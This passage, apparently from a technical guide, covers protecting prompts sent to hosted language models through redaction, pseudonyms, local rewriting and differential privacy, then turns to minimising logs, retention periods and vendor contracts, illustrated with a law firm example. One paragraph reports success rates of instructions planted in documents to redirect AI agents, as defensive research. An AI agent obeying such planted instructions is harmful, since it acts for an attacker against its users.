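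Detectors can miss identifiers in unusual text. In the same study, inserting invisible characters made a simple rule-based detector miss 99.7% of the identifiers it had previously caught. Text copied from a PDF can contain such characters by accident. An easy fix would be to convert text to a standard form before searching it, but none of the tested detectors did this. The learned detector handled invisible characters, but spelling out digits as words made it miss 28.2% of the identifiers it had previously caught.

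Redaction also makes some answers worse, because it can remove details the model needs, such as the employer's name in a request for an application letter. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tested redaction on real requests to ChatGPT, such as job applications and emails. When GPT-4o mini received the full requests, a judge model rated 88.2% of its answers at least as good as the original ones. When it received redacted requests, the figure was 77.2%.

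### Stand-ins that the operator can reverse

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with stand-ins that only the holder of a key or table can reverse. The firm's application replaces "Northgate" with "Company A", records the pair in a table, and puts "Northgate" back when the answer returns. The model can still distinguish the buyer from the seller, which would be difficult if both names were removed.

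Some stand-ins have to look realistic. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) divides sensitive values into two groups. For a card number, the model needs only the format, so the paper's program encrypts it into another number of the same length and decrypts it in the answer. For an age or a salary, the model needs roughly the right value, so the program adds random noise, which might change an age of 46 to 48. Translations into German were almost as good as those made without protection, and the program scored 100% on tasks with retrieved context. On questions about long texts, its answers had a similarity of 0.934 to those from unprotected text.

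The program's leakage function shows the limits of this approach. If a tool redacts the age in "My age is 26", the permitted leakage is "My age is []". If the tool encrypts the age instead, the leakage may also include the length of the hidden value. In either case, the leakage includes every word the detector didn't mark, so a proof that the card number is safe doesn't cover the rest of the prompt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave inferences from context to future work.

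Realistic stand-ins can also mislead an agent. In the *BodhiPromptShield* tests, a method that inserted plausible false values lowered an agent's helpfulness from 2.42 to 1.69 on a scale from 0 to 3, because the agent acted on them. With plain labels, which leaked about as often, helpfulness was 2.21. But labels cause problems in data analysis, where they may make up most of a table.

If the firm always replaces a company's name with the same stand-in, such as "Company A", the host can collect information about that company over several months. The firm can prevent this by choosing new stand-ins for each conversation, although the host might still recognise a clause it has seen before.

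The table that links stand-ins to names must itself be kept secret. If the firm gives each session a separate table and key, an intruder who steals one session's credentials can reverse only that session's stand-ins. Stealing the master secret used to derive the keys would expose every session's stand-ins. The firm should keep the table out of prompts, search indexes and general logs, and delete it when the task ends.

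The application should also wait as long as possible before restoring the real values. *BodhiPromptShield* compares two policies on 200 agent tasks. When the program restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of them were readable in the text it released to the agent, compared with 1.6% when it waited until an authorised tool needed them. The agent was about equally helpful under both policies.

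### Rewriting by a small local model

A local model can write a new prompt instead of removing words from the old one. In PAPILLON, a small model on the operator's machine reads the request and writes a less revealing one for the remote model. When the answer returns, the local model combines it with the original request. One user wanted to paraphrase a message saying that a named customer's outfit was ready. The local model asked the remote model only to paraphrase a message about a customer's attire and a suit for sale.

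With an eight-billion-parameter local model, PAPILLON gave final answers at least as good as the originals in 85.5% of cases and leaked an average of 7.5% of the private details. The local model alone scored 81.5%, so sending a rewritten request to an outside company added four percentage points. The remote model's fees rose by about a fifth because its answers were longer. One of the other local models hid people's names better than company names, but company names would matter more in the Northgate question.

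*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets users decide which personal details to send to ChatGPT. A local model highlights the details in a prompt before it is sent, and the user can replace each one with a label, generalise it or leave it. The extension restores the originals on screen afterwards. Twelve people tried it, and 84% of their attempts produced an answer they were happy with. They removed about twice as many details when GPT-4o did the highlighting as when the small local model did, but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that users can't tell how much a tool has missed.

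Huang and colleagues trained a rewriter to distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones. During training, a rewrite that leaked any unnecessary sensitive detail scored −1. Other rewrites scored higher the more necessary details they kept, with a penalty for length. The table compares this rewriter with other methods, including PUFT, an earlier method that prompts a local model to sort the details. A seven-billion-parameter local model writes the final answer, except in the Presidio row, where GPT-4o answers the redacted request directly and no local model is used.

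| Method | General requests that leaked an unnecessary detail | Medical requests that leaked one | General answers at least as good as GPT-4o's | Medical exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | All | All | 100% | 79.5% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 1.8% | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 55.0% | 93.5% | 59.0% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 20.3% | 96.0% | 49.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 4.2% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
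| Local model only | None | None | 89.9% | 47.3% |

PUFT did badly on the medical questions because it removed most of the facts that determined the answer. Presidio did well on them, presumably because the unnecessary details were of kinds it detects. But Presidio almost always leaked something in the general requests, where the unnecessary details included salaries and family histories.

These leakage figures count only details that survived word for word or in a close paraphrase. When a judge model also checked for facts a reader could infer or combine, it flagged 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts and 76.4% of PAPILLON's. The task may have needed some of the flagged details, and judge models are unreliable on this question, but the true leakage is probably well above 8%.

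About 7% of all rewrites also contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original prompt, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart. An invented fact in a legal question could change the answer, so a firm that uses a rewriter should show the lawyer the rewritten prompt.

### Noise with a differential privacy guarantee

None of these methods limits what an observer can infer from the text that remains. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit by adding randomness. In the local version, the operator randomises the text before sending it. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, give the definition. A randomised rewriting program *M* is (ε, δ)-locally differentially private if, for any two texts *x* and *y* and any output *z*,

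Pr[*M*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) = *z*] + δ.

The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose δ is zero and an observer thinks the question is equally likely to be about Northgate or Southgate. With ε = 0.1, seeing the output can raise the observer's confidence in the right answer from 50% to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%.

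Strong protection makes text useless because the definition applies to any two texts. If ε is small, a question about clause 14 must produce nearly the same range of outputs as a recipe for soup. Li and colleagues show the outputs of six programs for a short product review. At ε = 10, one program returned nothing, and another returned "I am being used by Asos." At ε = 1000, where the guarantee is practically meaningless, one still returned gibberish, while another returned the review almost unchanged.

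Some programs also report ε for a whole sentence, and others report it for each token. The per-token amounts add up, so a 20-token question with ε = 10 per token has a total ε of 200. To compare the programs fairly, the researchers gave an attacker a rewritten sentence and had it pick the original from two candidates. Against the two programs that added noise to a numerical representation of the whole sentence, the attacker did little better than guessing, even at a stated ε of 1000. But a classifier trained on those programs' output also lost much of its accuracy. The programs that worked token by token preserved more of the meaning but generally made the original easier to identify.

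An operator can add the noise only to sensitive words. *DP-IPI* (2026) does this for clues in medical records that identify a patient indirectly. The records stayed about as useful as before, and far more useful than when a program rewrote the whole text. But the guarantee covers only the words that a detector finds, so this method shares the weakness of redaction.

A capable model may also undo the noise. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) shows that language models can use context to reconstruct text after noise has been added word by word. In *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), remote models became much better at restoring altered words, both sensitive and harmless, once ε exceeded 4.

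Adding noise seems poorly suited to legal questions, because the answer can depend on a single word. Replacing "may" with "must", for example, changes what a clause means.

### Keeping sensitive requests in-house

The firm can also answer some requests entirely with its own model. A filter on the firm's server sends general questions to the outside host and keeps those about live deals in-house. The host still receives the full text of any sensitive request that the filter misclassifies. The safer default is to keep a request in-house unless the filter classifies it as harmless.

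The loss of quality depends on the task and the model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, local models with seven or eight billion parameters came close to GPT-4o on general requests, but they answered only 47% to 61% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. Those models are small by current standards, and a firm with better hardware could run a much stronger one.

*Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes other ways to divide the work. In one, called Minions, a long document stays on the local machine while the cloud model breaks the task into simpler steps, which the local model carries out. The law firm could ask the cloud model how to check whether a buyer's right to withdraw has expired, then have its own model apply the steps to clause 14. The host would receive no part of the contract. It would still learn what kind of question the firm was asking, and *Ask Without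 Telling* also covers attempts to hide this.

### Fewer passages and narrower tool arguments

In the original Northgate prompt, most of the sensitive text came from the firm's own files. The application should therefore look up which documents the lawyer may open and search only those. If it searches everything and discards forbidden passages afterwards, they may already be in the vector database's response and the trace. A permission check may not keep the partner's memo out of the prompt, since a lawyer on the deal may be allowed to read it. To exclude the memo, the firm needs a rule based on the task, such as searching only signed contracts when the question is about a clause.

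The application can also send fewer and shorter passages. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested how much of a prompt with worked examples a program could delete without changing the substance of the output. On average it could delete 65.3% of the characters, with a range of 38% to 87% depending on the model and settings. Worked examples are more repetitive than contracts, so the firm shouldn't expect to cut two-thirds of clause 14. But it could test whether three passages give the same answers as ten. Clauses often depend on definitions elsewhere in the contract, so a program that follows those references will probably choose better passages than one that picks those with the nearest embeddings.

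The firm can list the permitted fields for each tool. The calendar tool gets a start date and an end date, and the application deletes anything else the model adds, such as a note explaining the purpose of the search. Ordinary code has to do this, because models tend to fill in optional fields. Free-text fields need more care. The application can't delete an email's subject line, for example, but it can insert a fixed subject such as "Message from your lawyer".

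### What survives in retrieval, memory and tools

An application that masks a prompt only when it calls the model may already have copied the original elsewhere. *BodhiPromptShield* measures what share of identifiers reach a simple agent's search query, stored memory and tool-call arguments. Without protection, 48.7% of the identifiers in the paper's 300 documents reached the search query, 74.8% reached the tool and 100% reached memory. Memory received the most because the agent saved almost the full text, while a search query contains only keywords.

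Masking the text before the agent copied it reduced exposure in all three places. The share of identifiers that reached memory was 3.4% with the learned detector and 60.1% with Presidio, so masking early helps only if the detector is good.

The study also tested what an agent disclosed in its final action, such as sending an email. Replacing identifiers with labels reduced the share of exact identifiers in that action from 13.7% to about 3%. It had less effect on other secrets, because an agent that doesn't know a person's name can still report what the person did. A judge model found a leaked secret in 38.0% of tasks without protection and 29.0% with the learned detector, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop was significant for a larger agent from another model family.

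An attacker can also guess the missing values. When the researchers gave a model four candidates for each value the learned detector had removed, the model picked the right one 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the Northgate prompt, an attacker could realistically start with a list of four companies, since few are negotiating a purchase of that kind at any one time.

Masking doesn't stop an attacker who plants instructions for the agent in a document or message. Such attacks succeeded in 74.3% of unprotected tests and 63.5% of the best-protected ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But with masking, the attacker usually got a label instead of the real value.

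### One framework for every purpose

Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single framework can protect prompts in every context. They want a framework to give strong protection, preserve answer quality, run efficiently, adapt to different fields and be easy to use, but they say these aims conflict. For a tool to suit medicine, law and casual email, somebody has to specify what counts as sensitive in each, which makes the tool harder to use. Formal guarantees apply to the numbers that represent a text, but two texts with similar numbers may differ in what they reveal. Stronger guarantees therefore tend to reduce answer quality or speed.

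They also reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts, selected from 228 papers in four surveys. More than three-quarters of the 31 presented methods that were not designed for a specific use, and more than half did not discuss when their method would fail. The 11 privacy tools they found were all for general use. Five run models locally, four redact or disguise text, two use isolated hardware, and none uses differential privacy.

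The review of papers supports Ganesh and colleagues' concern better than the review of tools does. They found the tools through a general privacy list and searches for terms such as "prompt privacy", which would tend to miss a product made for hospitals. Programs such as llama.cpp run any model for any purpose, but that doesn't mean their developers claim one privacy policy suits everyone. The argument that the five aims conflict rests on experience, and nobody has proved that a future tool couldn't do well enough on all of them. Ganesh and colleagues accept that an imperfect general tool can be a useful baseline, but warn that people may share more because they feel protected.

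Their argument is much weaker against a pipeline with one fixed purpose, and they themselves recommend building separate applications for separate uses. If the law firm's assistant only answers questions about contracts, it doesn't need to adapt to medicine or casual email. The firm's engineers can configure it once, so the lawyers don't have to understand the settings.

A fixed purpose also makes testing practical, because the firm can test each field of its standard prompt. Zhou and colleagues had to search for the smallest sufficient version of every prompt separately. If the standard prompt has eight fields, testing each one first generalised and then removed on 200 past questions takes 8 × 2 × 200 = 3,200 model calls, plus another 200 for each combination the firm wants to check. If a reduced prompt gets all 200 questions right, the firm can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than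 about 1.5% of similar questions.

The text box is harder to control. A lawyer can paste in a whole email from Northgate's finance director, and testing the application on past questions wouldn't have prepared it for that. The firm could replace the box with a form that has fields for a contract, a clause number and a date. The host would then receive a standard question about whether a buyer can withdraw before that date, along with the clause and any definitions it uses. The host needs the clause's wording to answer, so if that wording is unusual enough to identify the contract, the firm has to run the question on its own model.

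## Designing logs that do not hold the conversation

A model host may need a prompt for only a few seconds, but a log of that prompt can last for months. Shortening the Northgate prompt and replacing its names would achieve little if the law firm's application first wrote the original question to a log and sent the log to a tracing service.

Logs also reach people who couldn't open the original files. The firm might let only the four lawyers on the deal read the partner's memo, but once an application copies the memo into a prompt and the prompt into a log, any engineer on call can read it. Log systems are searchable, so an intruder can look for "withdraw" or "password" as easily as an engineer can look for an error.

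The firm controls its own logs but can only ask vendors to limit theirs. The MiniMax incident showed that a zero data retention setting doesn't guarantee that vendors will comply.

### The open storage bucket at 302.ai

302.ai is a router that sells access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open one of 302.ai's storage buckets on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files, totalling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio made up about 98% of that.

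The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs. Each log contained prompts and responses, along with the model's name, the time, the cost and other metadata. Another 26,000 ZIP archives contained conversation summaries and the files users had attached. Some users had typed in their dates of birth, contact details or home addresses.

A prominent maker of sex dolls ran its customer support chatbot through 302.ai, and some of the chatbot's logs were in the bucket. The maker's customers, like Notion AI's, probably didn't know that another company handled their chats.

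302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental. It found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded the files, but that is reassuring only if 302.ai was recording who opened them.

To bill a customer, a router needs the account, the model, the token counts and the price. Some customers may have wanted 302.ai to keep their conversations, but it could have stored the text separately from the billing data, under different access rules. The same mistake with a bucket that held only billing data would have exposed a list of charges.

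Other companies have made similar mistakes. 404 Media reports that a badly configured database at Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models, gave a security researcher access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including complete chat histories. In January 2025, researchers found users' chat histories in data that DeepSeek had left exposed (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

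### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for traces, so an operator can change tracing vendors without rewriting its application. It calls each step in a trace a span and each named value on a span an attribute. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the attributes for an application that uses a language model and assigns each a requirement level. The table gives the main attributes.

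| Requirement level | Model call | Document search | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | Type of operation | Type of operation |
| Required in some conditions | Requested model, conversation identifier, error type | Data source, provider, error type | Error type |
| Recommended | Token counts, settings such as temperature, response identifier, reason for stopping | Number of results requested | Tool name, description and call identifier |
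| Opt-in | System prompt, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Query text, retrieved documents | Arguments, result |

OpenTelemetry's attributes for conversation content are all opt-in. The project considers prompts and answers sensitive and often large, so storing them can be expensive and may break privacy rules. Tracing libraries "SHOULD NOT capture them by default" but should let developers turn capture on.

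OpenTelemetry suggests recording the text on the spans only if the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules, for example while testing an application before release. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. A tracing library can support this with a hook, which is operator code that the library runs for each model call. The hook receives the messages, saves them in the operator's storage, and adds a reference to the span. The tracing vendor receives the reference, and engineers with the operator's permission can look up the text in the operator's storage. OpenTelemetry has yet to define a common format for these references.

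The hook can also defeat an operator's other precautions. Libraries are supposed to run it whether or not the operator has turned on content capture or plans to keep the trace. An operator that keeps 1% of its traces could therefore store all of its conversations without noticing.

Even with content capture off, a trace can contain sensitive data. The conversation identifier still links all of a conversation's requests. OpenTelemetry also has separate rules for ordinary web requests, which tell libraries to record the full address. If the application searches the calendar through an address that ends in "q=Halden", the trace may contain "Halden" even though the tool's arguments are switched off. Error messages are another common leak, because programmers often quote the input that caused the problem.

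### A standard that is still changing

An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* had a weaker default, allowing libraries to capture prompts as long as they offered a way to turn capture off. A 2024 OpenTelemetry example turns content capture on, with a comment explaining how to disable it. A developer who copied the example without reading the comment would have recorded every conversation.

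The conventions remain unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the gateway company TrueFoundry. On 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, warns that attribute names and structures may still change.

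Renaming an attribute can break a privacy filter. Some older libraries put the prompt in an attribute called `gen_ai.prompt`, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now lists as removed. The current attribute for the chat history is `gen_ai.input.messages`, so a filter that deletes only the old attribute would let the new one through after a library update. OpenTelemetry asks existing libraries to keep their old format until the developer opts in to the new one, so updating a library doesn't necessarily change the names, and one application can produce both.

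Wang describes an optional event that carries the chat history separately from the main trace, so an operator that filters its traces but not its events could still export the full conversation.

### Defaults in tracing products

Products differ in how closely they follow OpenTelemetry's default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how to export traces from Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant for the editor VS Code. Copilot leaves prompts and tool arguments out of the traces unless the developer changes a setting. The guide changes it to demonstrate a viewer that runs on the developer's own computer. If the developer later sends the traces to an outside vendor and forgets to change the setting back, the vendor gets the prompts, the system prompt, and the tools' arguments and results.

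The libraries supplied by LangSmith and Langfuse, two widely used tracing products, generally record inputs and outputs unless the developer hides or masks them. TrueFoundry has an option called Exclude Request Data for exported traces, which suggests that exports otherwise include the text. OpenObserve, another vendor, advises operators to put the full or redacted prompt and response in the trace, along with search queries, tool arguments and a session identifier that groups each user's traces.

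These companies sell tools for finding faults, and this advice makes sense for that purpose. But it means a product's support for OpenTelemetry doesn't show whether the product captures content. The firm can check by asking its assistant about an invented company and searching everything the application sends out for that company's name.

Developers will have more tracing code to check as AI writes more of it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write this code for new frameworks and engineers review it. Those reviewers should probably look at the content settings first.

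### A log record for the Northgate question

The last section limited the tracing service to step names, durations and error codes. Engineers usually want a little more, such as which model answered and roughly how long the prompt was. The table shows two versions of a single record that combines the steps of the Northgate request, with invented values. The first follows OpenObserve's advice without any redaction, and the second is what the firm could send instead.

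| Field | Naive record | Minimised record |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 9 June 2026, 14:07:23.418 | 9 June 2026, between 14:00 and 15:00 |
| User | The lawyer's email address and network address | A code that changes every day |
| Conversation | An identifier and the title "Northgate withdrawal from Halden purchase" | A random number for this request |
| Model | Provider, name and version | The same |
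| System prompt | Full text | "Version 12" |
| Question | Full text | Nothing |
| Document search | The question again, file names, passages, scores | Three passages found |
| Calendar search | "Halden", an end date of 30 June, the matching entry | One entry found |
| Warning | "No end time in 'Halden: exit options, Northgate'" | "Missing end time" |
| Answer | Full text | "Ended normally" |
| Input tokens | 3,184 | 3,001 to 4,000 |
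| Output tokens | 212 | 201 to 300 |
| Cost | $0.012732 | Nothing |
| Duration | 6.482 seconds, with the time for each step | 6.5 seconds, with rounded times for each step |

The naive record probably includes the name Northgate in eight places: the title, the question, the search query, a file name, the passages, the calendar entry, the warning and the answer. A developer who removed only the question and the answer would leave the name in the other six.

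An engineer can still answer many questions from the minimised record. If the assistant failed to mention the deadline, "One entry found" shows that the calendar returned something, so the fault is probably elsewhere. If answers are slow, the step times show which vendor to contact. The system prompt's version number, 12, is enough for anyone who can look up the text on the firm's server.

The log omits the cost because it would undo the rounding of the token counts. Suppose the host charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The two ranges in the table allow 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 combinations of input and output counts, but only 48 of them cost exactly $0.012732. The firm can instead total its costs once a day and record the total in its accounts.

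Rounding matters most when the length of a document identifies it. Suppose the firm's assistant sends whole contracts, and the firm has 2,000 of them, with lengths spread evenly over a range of 50,000 tokens. An exact token count would match only 0.04 other contracts on average, while a count rounded to the nearest 1,000 would match about 40. Rounding is also safer than adding random noise to each count, because someone with many records of the same document could average the noise away.

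Rounding the start time doesn't hide when a request happened if the application sends each record as soon as the request ends, because the tracing service can see when the record arrives. The firm can hold the records for an hour and send them in random order, but then its engineers learn about an outage an hour late. A reasonable compromise is to send a running count of errors immediately and the individual records later.

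### Removing text before it leaves

The firm's application should build the minimised record itself. Some vendors offer to mask sensitive text after they receive it, but an intruder on the vendor's incoming servers can copy the text before the vendor masks it. One of the model hosts in Dragos's study lost even requests it had rejected.

A vendor may also keep more than one version of the same data. Arize, a tracing company, converts incoming attributes to its own format and keeps the originals alongside the converted copies. A mask that covered only the converted copies would leave the text readable in the originals.

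Copying permitted fields into a new record is safer than deleting forbidden ones from the old record, because a program that deletes fields by name will send any new attribute that a library update adds. TrueFoundry's Exclude Request Data option deletes three of the company's own fields, and Wang advises customers to check any other attributes they send.

Logs should normally omit free text rather than redact it, because tools such as Presidio miss too much. Text filters also miss audio and images, which Datadog displays when they arrive inside recorded messages. A voice recording could therefore mention Northgate without the name appearing in any text field.

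### Why a plain hash of a phone number fails

Engineers often need some kind of user identifier, for instance to see whether one fault affected 50 people or hit the same person 50 times. Developers commonly use a hash of the identifier. Suppose an application knows its users by ten-digit phone numbers and logs a hash of each number with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but an attacker can run it forwards on every possible number. There are 10¹⁰ of them. At a billion guesses a second, this takes

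10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds,

and gives the attacker the phone number behind every hash in the log.

A slower hash function helps only when there are many candidates. If each guess took a tenth of a second, testing all 10¹⁰ numbers would take 32 years on one processor, or about 12 days on a thousand. But if the log contains hashes of the law firm's email addresses, the attacker can collect its 400 lawyers' addresses from the website and test them in 40 seconds.

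Hashes of prompts, which some applications log to spot repeated questions, have the same weakness. An attacker who knew the wording of the Northgate question but not the two company names could try a thousand names for each. At a billion guesses a second, checking all million combinations would take a thousandth of a second.

A keyed hash fixes this. The firm picks a long random key *K* and logs

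code = HMAC(*K*, phone number),

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. An attacker with the log can still list every phone number, but can't compute the matching codes without *K*. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The firm has to keep *K* away from the log and the tracing vendor. Anyone who gets both is back to the ten-second attack. And because the firm itself can still test whose code is whose, the codes are pseudonyms, which the GDPR treats as personal data.

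The firm should also use a different key for each vendor. If the tracing service and the invoicing service both received the same code for a client, they could join their records on it, just as they could with deal number 4471.

### Rotating the key

A keyed hash still gives the same person the same code every time. A lawyer who sends 12 requests a day for 250 working days would have 3,000 records under one code. One clue to the lawyer's identity, such as a complaint about a fault at a particular time, would link their name to all 3,000 records.

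If the firm uses a new random key every day, the same lawyer has 250 codes with 12 records each. The clue then identifies only one day's records. An engineer can still count how many people a fault affected on 9 June, but can't tell whether they are the same people as on 8 June.

The new keys have to be independent, because deriving them all from one master secret would be as risky as it is for stand-ins. The firm should generate each key at random and delete it after a day or two. Once the key is deleted, not even the firm can connect the code to the lawyer by testing names.

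Rotation doesn't remove other links between records. If only one lawyer in the firm uses the assistant at five in the morning, or only one has the trial version of a new tool, the tracing service can follow that person from day to day without a code. The firm could drop the tool's version number or report it only when at least ten people use the same version. Once the firm deletes the keys, it can no longer find a lawyer's records if the lawyer asks for them to be erased, and has to rely on the records expiring.

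### Sampling

Many operators keep only a random sample of their traces to save money. This also reduces exposure, but unevenly. If the firm keeps a share *p* of its requests, and *n* requests concern the same deal, the chance that it keeps at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, a single question about Northgate has a 1% chance of staying in the log. If lawyers ask 300 questions about the deal, the chance that at least one stays is 95%. Sampling therefore protects a one-off request much better than a long project. A common variation keeps every failed request, which makes unusual requests more likely to stay in the log.

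A sample that contains full text can still cause harm. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples and then tested secrets found in them. The firm should minimise each record before deciding which ones to keep.

### Retention, access and backups

Different records need to be kept for different lengths of time, so the firm shouldn't store them all in one place. The table shows one possible arrangement, with example retention periods.

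| Store | Contents | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, at the tracing service | Minimised records | All engineers, the vendor | 30 days |
| Conversations, on the firm's own server | Questions, passages and answers | An engineer with an open fault report, for a few hours | 3 days |
| Security log, on a separate server | Logins, who opened which conversation, which document numbers went to which vendor | Security staff | 12 months |

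The random number in the trace is the only link between the first two stores. It has to be random because a hash of the question would let an outsider test guesses at its wording. It also shouldn't be a public web link like Grok's.

Like zero data retention, a short retention period gives little protection against an intruder who keeps their access. Vyro AI, a company that makes image and chatbot apps, left a log database open to the internet. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the database held only several days of logs, but search engines had indexed it as early as February, so it may have been open for months. Anyone who returned every few days could have copied all the logs from that period. The logs included authentication tokens, which could have let an attacker take over accounts and read their older chats.

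Backups can preserve conversations beyond their retention period. If the firm deletes conversations after 3 days but keeps nightly backups for 90, a conversation can remain stored for about 93 days. The simplest solution is to leave conversations out of the backups, since nobody needs to restore a three-day-old debugging record. If the backup system copies the whole server, the firm can encrypt each day's conversations with a separate key and delete the key after three days. The conversations in old backups are then unreadable, provided that the backups don't also contain the key.

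Engineers also make copies when they paste traces into bug reports and chat messages, or turn an interesting failure into a permanent test case. These copies remain after the original is deleted. The firm can ask engineers to paste the random number instead of the text, and to rewrite test cases to use invented companies.

### What engineers and investigators lose

Minimised logs make debugging hardest when the answer is wrong but nothing has failed. Their record of a question about clause 14 would look the same if the search had returned clause 41, so an engineer needs the text to find the cause. The firm can add a button to the assistant that lets the lawyer report a bad answer and agree to share that conversation. The firm then keeps the conversation for 14 days instead of three. This will miss some faults, because users don't report wrong answers that sound plausible. The firm can look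 for those by running a fixed set of invented questions every night.

Detecting abuse is harder to reconcile with daily keys. Suppose somebody with a stolen password uses the assistant to collect one client's documents, a few each day. No single day looks unusual, and the log can't link the days because the user's code changes overnight. The firm can count documents per user on its own server, under the user's real account, and keep only the weekly totals. A safety filter can check each request as it arrives and store a verdict without the text. If the firm later discovers a kind of abuse that the filter wasn't designed to detect, the stored verdicts won't help, and the text will no longer be available to recheck.

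A security investigation often needs old records. If a vendor told the firm in November about a breach in July, like the earliest one Dragos found, the firm's conversations and traces from July would no longer exist. The firm could still use its security log to see which document numbers it had sent to that vendor and work out which clients to tell. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, which is too little time to reconstruct a list from memory.

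That log is sensitive too, because anyone who can match document numbers to files could see which deals the firm was working on and when. But an intruder would need access to two of the firm's own systems to learn this, and still would not get the text of the questions.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

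The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The law firm's contract assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's category for the justice system covers AI for courts and other judicial authorities, not for lawyers advising a client. If the same firm used a model to rank job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk.

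A firm that must keep logs doesn't necessarily have to keep conversations. Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. For the hiring tool, the firm could log the model's version, the time, the score, and which employee reviewed it. It could leave out the text of the application, which the firm already stores in its personnel system.

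If a rejected applicant claims the model treated them unfairly, the firm may need the exact prompt to check, since a reworded instruction or a missing page could have changed the score. Deleting the prompt after three days would follow the principle of data minimisation but destroy the best evidence of what happened. For a system that affects people's jobs, keeping full records for six months on the firm's own server, with restricted access, is probably easier to defend than deleting them after three days, and the tracing vendor doesn't need a copy.

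### Court orders that stop deletion

A court can override a retention schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted themselves. The order applied to consumer accounts and most customers of OpenAI's developer service, but OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or developers with zero data retention agreements.

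OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The court also restricted who could see the conversations, but people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed, as the experiments with redacted interviews showed.

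The order turned OpenAI's 30-day retention period into an open-ended one without any change to customers' contracts. Zero data retention protected customers from this because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve.

The law firm could receive such an order itself. If Northgate's withdrawal led to a lawsuit, the firm might have to preserve its records of the deal, including the assistant's logs, even if legal privilege prevented the other side from ever reading them. In the United States, this duty can begin before any court order, as soon as an organisation reasonably expects a lawsuit. A firm that shortened its retention period at that point could face penalties for destroying evidence, so it should choose its periods in advance and record the reasons.

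The firm should also be able to stop deletion for one deal without stopping it for the others. When a legal hold begins, the firm can copy the relevant conversations into a separate store and let the rest expire as usual. If it encrypts each day's conversations with a separate key, it must copy them before deleting that day's key. That gives the firm three days to find the right records, unless the hold also pauses key deletion.

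## Enforcing and testing vendors' promises

The law firm can check that its own server has deleted last week's conversations, but it can't search a vendor's disks, so it needs some other reason to believe that the vendor deletes them too.

A promise, such as a contract clause, a privacy policy or a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, states what the vendor intends to do. If the vendor breaks it and the firm finds out, the firm may have a legal claim. A test can show that a vendor broke its promise but can't prove that the vendor keeps it. A technical barrier, such as encryption with a key the vendor doesn't have, stops the vendor from reading the text even if it wants to, unless the barrier has a flaw.

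### What a contract can require

Article 28 of the GDPR sets minimum terms for contracts under which one company, the processor, handles personal data for another, the controller. Here the firm is the controller, and most of its vendors are processors. A processor must follow the firm's documented instructions, keep the data secure, bind its staff to confidentiality, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also give the firm the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

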